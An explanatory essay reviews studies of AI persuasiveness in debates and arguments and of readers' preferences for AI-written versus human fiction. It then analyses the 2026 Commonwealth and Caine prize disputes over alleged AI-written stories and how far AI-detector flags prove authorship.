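IBM began work on an earlier debating machine, Project Debater, in 2012. The system searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, combined them with passages that people had written or edited, and used a template to arrange the result. In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate opening speeches on 78 motions. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems, including one based on GPT-2, and a little below human experts. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim calls it "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert debaters. The researchers concluded that humans still prevailed at debating and that substantial progress would need new paradigms, and large language models have since provided one.

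In April 2024, Anthropic compared several of its models with crowd workers who wrote arguments of about 250 words on emerging issues such as the regulation of AI companions. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it. The human arguments increased agreement most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, was not statistically significant. The writers had no particular training in persuasion, although the best could earn a bonus. Anthropic also averaged Claude's results over four different prompts, so a campaign that used only the best prompt would probably have got more persuasive arguments from the same model.

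The experiment's control was weak. Its readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly anyone changes their answer about such facts for any reason. This weakness matters little for comparing Claude with the human writers.

Anthropic also found that each new generation of its models was more persuasive than the last. But *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* later found that, for political messages of about 200 words, making models larger helped less and less. The paper suggests that larger models may have persuasive abilities that a message of this length doesn't reveal. The AI's large lead in the later chat contests fits this suggestion, though those models differed from their predecessors in more than size.

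In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes. Each person argued an assigned side, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards their opponent's side. Some opponents, both human and AI, were given the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of producing more agreement than a human without it. The researchers calculate that this made GPT-4 more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties (1.812/2.812 = 0.644). When neither had the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, but the difference was not significant.

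The study became known as evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. Testing that claim requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it, because GPT-4's advantage over humans could come from the model instead of the data. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (P = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error in September 2026, and the difference is no longer significant (P = 0.07). The estimated benefit of the data is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. Personal data may well help, but this experiment was too small to establish that it does.

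GPT-4 also did this in fewer words than its human opponents. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage. So GPT-4's lead here can't come from writing more, which seems to explain the AI's lead over champion debaters.

In many early comparisons, the human persuaders had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for each success. People took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. The paper's 2026 revision covers two models.

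Participants chose the persuader's assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. The software assigned right and wrong answers equally often, so someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen the assigned answer about half the time. Claude therefore raised that rate by about 17.5 percentage points, and the humans raised it by about 9.9. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. The second model, DeepSeek v3, showed no significant overall lead over the humans, but this comparison was weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

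Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies that compared models with people and found essentially no average difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations, p = .530). This average is a poor guide to any particular contest because it combines quite different models and tasks. Differences in the model, the design of the conversation and the subject accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies, although some of that fit may be due to chance because there were so few studies.

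### Winning, ratings and changed minds

Project Debater's public debut in February 2019 illustrates why winning a debate, being rated persuasive and changing minds don't always go together. It argued that governments should subsidise preschool, against Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Beforehand, 79% favoured subsidies, 13% opposed them and the rest were undecided, so Project Debater could gain at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could gain up to 87%.

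Suppose the audience had been 1,000 people and each debater had won over a tenth of those not yet on their side. Project Debater would have gained 21 people and Natarajan 87. After subtracting the people each side lost, support for subsidies would have fallen from 790 to 732, and opposition would have risen from 130 to 204. Natarajan would have won easily even though both debaters persuaded the same share of the people they could still win over.

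Most of this imaginary audience would still agree with the machine, and many might rate its speech better. Similarly, readers rated Project Debater's real opening speeches almost as highly as those of experts, but Nature Asia noted when the paper came out that the system had yet to win a debate. The before-and-after vote also measures changed minds imperfectly, because it had no control group.

After the Oxford-style debates, raters' opinions tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that was the model or a human. This association alone doesn't show whether they recognised the arguments that had persuaded them, adjusted their opinions to match their verdicts, or gave the win to whichever side they already found easier to accept.

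Readers' ratings and decisions differed more clearly in a study of explanations of AI predictions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues report that Martens and colleagues rewrote technical explanations as ordinary prose. Readers found the prose more convincing in 90% or 93% of cases, depending on the type of explanation. When the researchers tested how one type affected decisions, the prose helped people understand the AI's reasoning but did not make them agree with its decisions more often.

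Results can also depend on whose opinion a study measures. Salvi and colleagues measured the opponent's, just after the opponent had spent ten minutes defending the other side. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to end up more attached to the side they had argued. One debater could therefore count as more persuasive than another just by hardening the opponent's views less. An audience has no position to defend and may be easier to persuade. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) found that models often swayed both participants and audiences, and that people responded differently when they suspected AI was involved.

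### Prose and storytelling

Anthropic's 2024 test gives some evidence that literary skill doesn't make arguments much more persuasive. One prompt asked the model to write as an expert persuader, mixing emotional, logical and ethical appeals, while another asked for convincing logical reasoning. Rhetorical and emotional language worked less well than reasoning and evidence, even when the evidence was inaccurate. But the comparison doesn't isolate style, because a model that uses more of its 250 words on emotion has less room for evidence.

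In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, humans told more stories, expressed more support and trust, and wrote text that was easier to read. GPT-4 relied more on logic and facts, and was at least as persuasive. The humans were crowd workers writing under time limits, so this is weak evidence about what a skilled storyteller could do. In the Oxford-style debates, the model scored higher than its opponents on presentation but was no more convincing, which also suggests that better style may not make an argument more persuasive.

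Confident wording is a more promising explanation, but the evidence for it is still weak. Liu and colleagues counted several features of the persuaders' messages, including length, emotional tone, cautious phrases such as "maybe" and confident words such as "completely" and "totally". When they put all of these in one statistical model, only the confident words helped explain Claude's advantage over humans. But DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and persuaded fewer people. Nobody randomly varied the wording, so these words may also just reflect some other difference in how the models write.

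In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of an AI's explanations. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. The explanations were roughly similar in length and reading level. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, so their decisions were no more accurate overall. An unplanned analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made people slower and worse at telling the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes.

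These explanations were "narrative" only in that they were written in sentences, without characters or plot. The extremely persuasive ones contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which most readers would not call good prose. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a persuasive explanation but provides hardly any evidence about stories. A direct test would have skilled fiction writers and a model each present the same facts twice, once as an argument and once as a story, and would compare readers' attitudes with those of a control group.

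## Stories and passages judged by ordinary readers

For *Bot or not* (2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 2,587 American adults, aged 18 to 81, to read short stories by ChatGPT and by published authors. The participants rated the AI stories higher and couldn't reliably tell them from the human ones. But they also rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it, whether or not that was true.

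The three human stories came from established literary publications, so editors had already thought them worth printing. ChatGPT 4.0, an old model by 2026, wrote the other three. Each story took about five minutes to read, according to The Indian Express. A Ukrainian news report, Інше ТВ's *Не такі вже й помиї* (2026), describes the AI stories as versions of the human ones. If that is right, the experiment mostly tested how well ChatGPT could write up situations that published authors had invented.

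In the first experiment, 1,682 people each read one story. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Weisberg explains in La Nación's *Los lectores prefieren las historias creadas por una IA* that readers rated the story's quality by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about it, such as that the style was advanced or the characters had depth. They also filled in the Story World Absorption Scale, a questionnaire about how much a story holds readers' attention and engages their emotions.

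According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher than the human ones for quality and 8% higher for absorption. Believing that a person had written them added about another 3%. These differences are small, since a 6% lead would be about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale where the human stories averaged 4.5. The sample was also small, with only three stories of each kind. With 1,682 readers, we can be fairly confident that people prefer these three AI stories to the three human ones, but three other human stories from the same journals might have beaten ChatGPT's.

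Sears and Weisberg's results reappeared in the news for months. In December 2026, the American radio programme Marketplace presented them as a new study in *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?*, but newspapers had covered the same paper in August.

### Preferring AI stories and human authors

It may seem contradictory that readers preferred both AI stories and stories they believed to be human. But the text and the label are separate influences on a rating, and they can point in opposite directions. Suppose a human story labelled as AI scores 100, that ChatGPT's text adds 6 points, and that a human label adds 3:

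| Actual author | Readers told "ChatGPT" | Readers told "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT | 106 | 109 |

The AI stories score 6 points higher in either column, and the human label adds 3 points in either row. Sears and Weisberg write, "People actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse." Each participant read only one story, so nobody had to notice the conflict between their taste and their opinion of AI.

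AI stories that readers believed were written by humans have the highest score in the table, which is also what the researchers found. Judging by the table, AI stories would still lead by 106 to 103 if every label were true, but their advantage would be half as large. This assumes that the label matters equally for both kinds of story. Some participants may also have disbelieved the label, in which case the experiment underestimates how much authorship matters to people who are sure who wrote a story.

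### Guessing the author

In the second and third experiments, people read one human and one AI story and guessed which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi. Wyniki nowego badania* reports 39.93% correct guesses among 424 people and 51.97% among 481. Sears and Weisberg found no general evidence that people could tell the stories apart.

In the first of these results, only 40% of the 424 participants answered correctly, which is unlikely to be bad luck. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, the share of correct answers would have fallen within about 5 points of 50% in 95 of every 100 repetitions. The participants seem to have noticed a real difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Those who judged by the language or by their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong, which would make sense if they liked the AI story better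 and assumed that a human must have written the better story.

The third experiment took place months later, when more people had used AI. Its participants may have learned to distrust the old clues without learning any better ones. But they were different people from those in the earlier experiments, so we can't be sure that any learning took place.

Each step up in self-rated AI expertise went with 14% higher odds of a correct answer, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%. Weisberg thinks familiarity with AI helps people spot habits such as frequent dashes and sentences of the form "not only X but also Y". Self-rated expertise in literature didn't help, but people who consider themselves well read haven't necessarily trained as writers, so this is weak evidence about expert readers.

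In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and tried to say whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

### Quizzes open to everyone

In March 2026, The New York Times published an online quiz with five pairs of passages, each with one passage written by a human and one by AI. More than 86,000 readers took it, and 54% preferred the AI writing. With so many readers, random error is negligible, but the result still depends on only five pairs of passages. If readers had split evenly on four pairs and 70% had chosen the AI passage in the fifth, the overall figure would also be 54%. The editors could then have reversed the result by choosing a better human passage for that pair.

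In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", although he accepts that most people probably have trouble identifying AI writing and probably think it reads better. One problem is that the readers selected themselves. People who click on a newspaper quiz about AI may be unusually interested in the subject, or unusually keen to prove they can't be fooled.

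The passages were also short excerpts. A paragraph from a novel often depends on what came before it, and a plain sentence can move a reader who has spent 200 pages with the character. A passage that an AI writes for a quiz loses no such context, because it was never part of a longer work. One commenter on Read's article adds that language models have more trouble controlling a long story than writing sentences, which an excerpt can't show. Asking which passage "reads better" may also have encouraged people to favor smooth prose.

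The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence avoided the excerpt problem by testing readers on complete stories. In August 2025, he posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words each on his blog, some by AI and some by established authors, including Robin Hobb and Lawrence himself. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and couldn't reliably identify them.

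These readers were also volunteers, and most of them dropped out. Lawrence (2025) counted about 3,000 votes on who wrote the first story, but the number fell fairly steadily to 1,129. The people who stayed were presumably more patient or fonder of very short fiction, so a different mix of readers judged the later stories. Lawrence also points out that his voters like novels and tend to give short stories low ratings. A writer who is good at 800-page fantasies may have no special skill at writing 350-word stories.

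Sears and Weisberg's participants also preferred the AI writing, even though no headline about AI had attracted them to the study. The preference is therefore probably real for short texts and readers like these. It is much harder to say how large it would be with a fairer sample of human writing.

### Why readers might prefer AI writing

The best-known explanation comes from a 2024 study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, who asked non-experts to identify poems as human or AI. Read reports that they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Porter and Machery think non-experts like AI poems more because they are simpler and easier to understand, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for machine incoherence.

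Earlier research on poetry produced mixed results, partly because researchers chose the AI poems in different ways. Köbis and Mossink found that people could recognise AI poems picked at random but not ones that a person had selected as the best. Human selection can therefore affect a comparison a good deal, and someone who generates twenty stories and enters the best one is testing the combination of AI and a human editor.

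Weisberg gives a similar explanation for the short story results. The AI stories usually stated their themes outright, while the human ones left readers to work them out from what the characters said and did. Sears and Weisberg also suggest that the AI stories were more cheerful, and that training on huge amounts of text smooths away individual quirks. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the research, told Il Foglio that the models learn to be "a sort of average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who has something to offer almost everyone.

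Read doubts that clarity appeals to people for its own sake. He suggests that readers first guess which text is human, using mistaken ideas about how machines write, and then prefer that text because they believe a person wrote it. If so, a blind test would measure how well people recognise AI style, and the preference for smooth writing would disappear once readers learned to associate smoothness with machines. He sees signs of this on social media, where people are already suspicious of dashes.

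Sears and Weisberg's first experiment counts against Read's account as the main explanation. The researchers told readers who the author was, and the AI stories still came out ahead. The sizes of the effects also fit the account badly. Suppose blind readers mistake the AI story for the human one 60% of the time and guess correctly the other 40%. If believing that a human wrote a story raises its rating by 3%, their guesses would give the AI story a lead of only (0.60 − 0.40) × 3% = 0.6%, far less than its 6% lead for quality. A reader's own suspicion may affect ratings more than a researcher's label does, but its effect would have to be about ten times as large to explain that lead.

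Simplicity remains a plausible explanation, though none of these studies tested it separately. The AI stories were also more cheerful and more conventional, and any of these qualities might have pleased readers. Researchers could test the effect of clarity by rewriting the published stories to state their themes, without changing the plots or the mood. If readers then rated them as highly as ChatGPT's stories, clarity would account for most of the gap.

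Poetry may also be a special case. Read suspects that novices and regular readers disagree about poems more than about most writing, and quotes a poetry teacher's complaint that people badly want poems to rhyme. A short story in ordinary prose is easier for someone who rarely reads fiction, so the same explanation may be right for poems but matter less for stories.

### Labels on stories and labels on arguments

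The attribution effect, the change in a text's rating caused by what readers are told about its author, has appeared in many other experiments. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen, with 27,491 participants in total. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and those who thought a machine had written them gave lower ratings. This penalty persisted across poetry and prose, the first and third person, different emotional tones, and characters who were humans, animals, aliens or robots.

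Messingschlager and Appel (2022) isolated the effect of the authorship label by giving everyone the same human-written stories. Readers felt less drawn into a story set in the present day when they believed an AI had written it, but the label mattered less for science fiction. Readers may value an author's first-hand experience less when the story describes a world where nobody has lived.

The label can also matter more than it did for Sears and Weisberg. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* (2024), readers felt more empathy for stories ChatGPT wrote in response to their own stories than for human stories chosen from a collection, with average scores of 4.30 and 3.96. When the researchers told readers who wrote each story, the scores were 4.02 and 3.93, and the difference was no longer significant. In another comparison, the AI stories also came from a collection,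 and the human stories led by 4.01 to 3.83 without labels and by 4.10 to 3.61 with them. Disclosure could erase AI's lead in the first comparison, so the invented table above may overstate how well AI fiction holds up when it is honestly labelled.

AI models that judge writing have a similar bias, as the title of *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) suggests.

For persuasive messages, labels seem to matter much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage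 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

One possible reason is that people judge a story partly as something its author has done. Gautam Mehra, who runs an AI research firm, told The Indian Express that effort has meaning in itself, and compared human writing to a handwritten letter beside a perfectly printed one. Someone deciding whether colleges should pay athletes has less reason to care about effort, because the millions of dollars a sport brings in matter just as much when a machine points them out. This fits the results of the chat contests, where persuaders who made more factual claims tended to have larger effects.

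But the studies also measured different things. Most of the fiction experiments recorded what readers thought of the text, while Gallegos and colleagues' main result was a change in opinion about something other than the text. A label might lower readers' opinion of an argument without making it less persuasive. Stories written to persuade fall between these two cases. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment by Chu and Liu in which readers gave poor ratings to stories labelled as AI, whether or not AI had written them. Two of the three sets of stories were about health. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated* reports that the AI stories were as persuasive as the human ones, but that the AI label made readers more critical.

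Labels may also have a small effect on persuasion that Gallegos and colleagues couldn't detect. If a label reduced the effect of a message by 3%, the size of the penalty in Sears and Weisberg's experiment, a shift of 10 percentage points would become 9.7. An experiment with 1,600 people is far too small to detect that difference, which would hardly matter in an election anyway. If a law required labels, voters would know who wrote a leaflet but would not be much better protected from it. The same label on a novel might put off some readers.

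### What popularity measures

Readers may prefer a story because they enjoyed it more, understood it more easily or thought it was better written, and a single preference doesn't separate these reasons. Separate ratings can help. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024) compared stories by unaided writers with stories by writers who could ask an AI for ideas. Readers rated the stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas as more enjoyable, better written and less boring, but no funnier. However, readers who enjoy a story may rate it highly on most qualities, including the depth of its characters.

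The case for trusting popular preference is that stories are meant for readers, most of whom are not critics. A blind test also keeps a famous name or prestigious journal from swaying them. Il Foglio's article calls it an "aesthetic prejudice" to think that a story gains value from the life and hard work behind it. If people enjoy a story more, find it more absorbing and think its characters are deeper, it seems arrogant to tell them they are wrong.

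Ordinary readers are good judges of whether they enjoyed a story. They are less reliable about whether it is well made, because some qualities take practice to notice and others only emerge on a second reading. The commenter on Read's article recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names. The students often preferred mediocre poems and dismissed difficult ones as incoherent. This could mean that famous poets are overrated or that readers judge poems poorly without context, and the experiment alone doesn't show which.

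A published story may be hard to follow because it is subtle or because its author failed to make it clear, and ordinary readers may give it low ratings in either case. Expert readers can help tell the two apart, though their own tastes and loyalties may influence their judgment.

Popular preference has another weakness when one of the writers is a chatbot. During training, companies show people two or more answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use the choices to build a model that predicts people's preferences, then adjust the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Asking readers to pick the better of two passages is much like this training exercise. The chatbot's success is real, but it is weaker evidence of general literary ability than the same success would be from a novelist, who had no such practice.

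Tests of single stories also can't show how similar AI stories are to each other. In the study on AI ideas, the stories people wrote with those ideas were less varied as a group. Someone who reads one AI story may find it charming but can't tell whether the next nine will resemble it. Readers' preference for such stories might fade after a month of reading them, or it might last, as many readers of romance and detective novels like a familiar formula. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this, and none used a text close to the length of a novel.

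Sales show what people choose to read with their own money, which ratings from people paid to finish a story can't show. Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which books with signs of AI writing sold less well than human-written ones. Readers may have disliked the books, but they may never have opened them. Someone who lets an AI write a novel may also spend less on its cover and advertising. Sales therefore can't show whether the people who didn't buy a book would have enjoyed it. A bookseller could learn more by giving customers the opening chapters of both kinds of novel, with truthful labels, and recording which ones they pay to finish.

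## The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

A literary prize can become an accidental test of AI writing if someone enters an AI-generated story as their own. Researchers who run experiments on AI fiction know where each story came from, but the judges of such a prize don't know they are taking part in a test. In May 2026, readers alleged that some entrants had done this at the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, an annual award for unpublished fiction by writers from Commonwealth countries. The accused writers deny it, and the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, investigated and concluded that they had not used AI.

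### From 7,806 entries to one winner

A team of readers made the first selection, and a panel of five judges chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty made the rest. Together they cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five, one winner for each region, according to The Free Press (2026). The judges did not see the writers' names. Each regional winner received £2,500, and Granta, a British literary magazine, published the winning stories on its website in May, as it had every year since 2012. Granta's editors copy-edited the stories but had no part in choosing them.

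Within days, readers were criticizing the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes an 18 May post by Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on AI, saying it was apparently "a 100% AI generated story". The researcher Nabeel Qureshi pointed to sentences like "Not X, not Y, but Z". Others mocked similes such as "her laugh is bright as zinc", and Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in 3,385 words. Nazir insists that the story is his own work. These clues are weak evidence against him, because chatbots learned these patterns from human writers, and readers in experiments have often failed to identify AI stories.

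Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classed all of Nazir's story and all of "The Bastion's Shadow" by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta as AI-generated. It also flagged most of "Mehendi Nights" by the Indian writer Sharon Aruparayil, with Scroll.in reporting a figure of 88% and UnHerd's *Invasion of the literary bots* (2026) reporting 92%. These percentages seem to be the share of the text that Pangram attributes to AI, not the probability that Aruparayil used it.

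Aruparayil told Vauhini Vara, for The Atlantic's *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026), that she had not used AI at any stage. She said she had saved time-stamped drafts but declined to share them with the magazine. DeMicoli did not reply to Vara, but the Foundation said that every shortlisted writer had personally stated that no AI was used, and Granta later wrote that the authors had "strongly rejected" the accusations. The Foundation's review cleared all three.

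Other software gave the opposite result for Nazir's story. The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* reports that QuillBot put the likelihood of machine authorship at zero and another tool classed the story as entirely human. When the newspaper ran the story through Pangram, the result was again AI. One of the stated reasons was the group of three in "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa", although human writers have always grouped things in threes. The conflicting results don't simply cancel out, since one detector may be much more accurate than another.

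Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked the chatbot Claude about the story, and it answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". NDTV's *The Curious Case Of An Award-Winning Story That Is Likely AI-Written* (2026) adds Claude's caveat that some unusually specific passages seemed human, and that AI might have elaborated around a human core. Claude's "almost certainly" doesn't tell us how often it is wrong about such stories. Rausing said that perhaps nobody would ever know how it was written.

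### The Foundation's review

Razmi Farook, the Foundation's director-general, set out its position on detectors on 19 May. Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the entries are unpublished and that giving them to an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership. This is a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but a weaker reason not to scan the five winning stories. Anyone could read those online by then, and the Foundation could have asked the writers for permission.

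Over about a month, the Foundation interviewed the regional winners about how they had worked, examined their drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. It did not use AI detectors. On 22 June, it announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories" (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*).

Granta first said it would keep the stories online "until definite evidence comes to light", according to Rowe's *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story*. By the time the Foundation announced its conclusion, the magazine's trust had decided to end all external publishing partnerships. Scroll.in quotes its explanation, which refers to "speculation" about AI and the magazine's "editorial integrity". Granta did not say that any of the writers had used AI.

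The Foundation still named Nazir the overall winner on 30 June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, 2026). The award is worth £5,000. Doughty called the story original, poetic and deeply moving (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). The Foundation has since delayed the opening of the next prize from autumn 2026 to January 2027 to review its rules (The Indian Express, *AI scandal fallout*, 2026).

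### What a prize could show about parity

A prize like this would be a demanding test of AI fiction if we knew how each entry had been written. The judges are experts who choose from thousands of stories by people who wanted to win, and they read without seeing the writers' names, as in a blind comparison. By contrast, the experiment by Sears and Weisberg used three human stories and ordinary readers.

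The 2026 prize can't settle whether AI writes as well as skilled human writers, because the authorship of some of the stories is still disputed. If the Foundation is right, people wrote all five winning stories, and the result is not evidence of what AI can do.

Even if the accusers were right about one story, the result would be hard to interpret without knowing how many AI stories had lost. If AI stories were as likely to win as human ones and made up a fifth of the entries, we would expect an average of one AI winner among the five. If they made up only 1%, or 78 entries, we would expect an average of 0.05, so one winner would suggest that AI stories did unusually well or that one of them was lucky. The winning story might also have been a collaboration, with a person choosing or rewriting what the AI produced.

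Expert readers also disagree about whether "The Serpent in the Grove" is any good. Sharma Taylor, the judge for the Caribbean, called its language "precise yet richly evocative". Kevin Jared Hosein, who won the Caribbean prize in 2015, thinks its metaphors serve neither the characters nor the narrative. But Hosein judged it after the accusations, and people tend to rate a story lower when they think a machine wrote it. The panel's opinion is better evidence in this respect because it came before the accusations.

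The critic Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, blames the taste of literary institutions. She argues they have rewarded a recognisable formula for postcolonial fiction, full of dense atmosphere, labour and poverty, which a language model can easily reproduce. If she is right, a win by an AI story would partly show how well models imitate what this kind of prize rewards, and would be weaker evidence that they could write well in a style without an established formula.

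### How much a flag proves

Pangram puts its AI detector's accuracy, the usual measure of reliability, at 99%, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. But a writer facing an accusation needs to know the false-positive rate, the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and accuracy doesn't determine it. In a test on 100 human and 100 AI texts, a detector that flagged two human texts and caught all the AI ones would be 99% accurate, as would one that flagged no human texts and missed two AI ones.

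The meaning of a flag also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of entries that AI really wrote:

chance that a flagged story is AI = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Nobody knows what share of the 7,806 entries were AI stories. The table uses the example of a detector that catches 99% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Both rates are invented.

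| Share of entries by AI | AI stories flagged | Human stories flagged | Chance that a flagged story is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 78 | 9% |
| 1% | 77 | 77 | 50% |
| 10% | 773 | 70 | 92% |

The same detector's flags would therefore be correct for one flagged story in eleven or about eleven in twelve, depending on how many entrants had cheated. In the middle row, disqualifying every flagged entry would exclude 77 honest writers.

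The false-positive rate matters just as much. A flag in the middle row would be right 91% of the time if the rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, but only 17% of the time if it were 5%. The rate may also differ between groups of writers. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) objects that detectors are biased against people who write "non-standard" English, and the prize attracts entries from all over the Commonwealth. A clean result would also be weak evidence that a person wrote the story, because detectors can miss the output of models fine-tuned on an author's work.

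### Fifteen years of winners

Vara's reporting for The Atlantic included a check of the prize's winners since 2012. According to Kejera, Pangram found some use of AI in Nazir's story and two others, and nobody had asked the writers' permission to test their work. Jenna Russell, a Pangram researcher, said no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. NDTV reported that the company also claimed to have found AI writing in the overall winning story from 2025. The Foundation reviewed only the 2026 winners, but Farook said she was disappointed that previous writers' work had been called into question too.

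The 55 regional winners from 2012 to 2022, five a year, are a useful test of the detector. AI almost certainly wrote none of them, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, which is good evidence that it doesn't routinely mistake this sort of fiction for AI writing. But 55 stories are too few to rule out a fairly high error rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human stories would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the 55. The stories had also been online for years, so Pangram may have trained its software on some of them as examples of human writing.

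If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written stories and its mistakes are independent, it would flag three or more out of five only about once in 860 times. That isn't the probability that people wrote all five winning stories. The mistakes may not be independent, since one panel chose all five stories and may have liked a style that the detector tends to flag. People also test the winners of many competitions, and we mostly hear about the ones with several flags. The three flags were a good reason to investigate, but this calculation can't show how any particular story was written.

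### Drafts as evidence

Drafts are more direct evidence because they show how the story developed. A file history with hundreds of small changes over several weeks, including abandoned scenes and clumsy early sentences, would be tedious to fake. An interviewer can then check whether the writer remembers why they cut a scene.

This evidence has its own weaknesses. A timestamp shows when someone saved a file, but a chatbot could have written the text. Someone could ask a chatbot for a rough draft and several revisions, then save them on different days. Honest writers may have little to show if they work on paper or overwrite their files. Nazir has said that health conditions prevent him from typing for long, so he writes mostly by speech-to-text, which may leave different records from typing.

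The strength of drafts as evidence depends on how often honest writers and writers who used AI could each produce convincing ones. A flagged story in the middle row of the table has a 50% chance of being AI. If 95% of honest writers and 20% of those who used AI could pass a review, the odds that a writer who passed had used AI would be 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. If 80% of the AI users could pass, the probability would be 46%, so the review would have changed the estimate very little. These rates are guesses too. The Foundation listed the kinds of evidence it examined in its statement but didn't say what they showed about each story, so outsiders can't judge how hard its review was to pass.

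A similar dispute followed at the Caine Prize for African Writing. The Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza won its £10,000 award on 6 October 2026 for "The Blue Fighter". Days later, Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story. Kundizeza denied using AI, and on 12 November the prize cleared him and declared the story "human written".

Fleming's *African writing award probe finds ‘no evidence’ winning story was AI generated* reports that the organisers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the journal that had first published the story. They also had an independent digital forensic investigator analyse the metadata of his drafts, which records when and how the files were made. Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation* reports that they examined his emails and spoke to the poet whose work had inspired him. This is stronger evidence than drafts alone, because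 a writer faking it would have to deceive an outside specialist and match other people's recollections.

Vara told the BBC that every earlier Caine winner she had tested came out as "100% human". If the review was right, the same detector that had correctly classified those stories labelled almost all of a human-written one as AI. Kundizeza also noted that nearly all the major accusations of this kind had targeted non-white writers. This could reflect bias in the software, in people's choice of whom to test, or in both, and we can't tell which from the prize cases alone.

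For 2027, the Caine Prize requires publishers to declare any AI use in the stories they submit. AI-generated text is ineligible even if a person has rewritten it, though writers may use spelling and grammar tools, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). The organisers must get a writer's consent before running a story through a detector, but anyone else can run the winning story through one once it is published.

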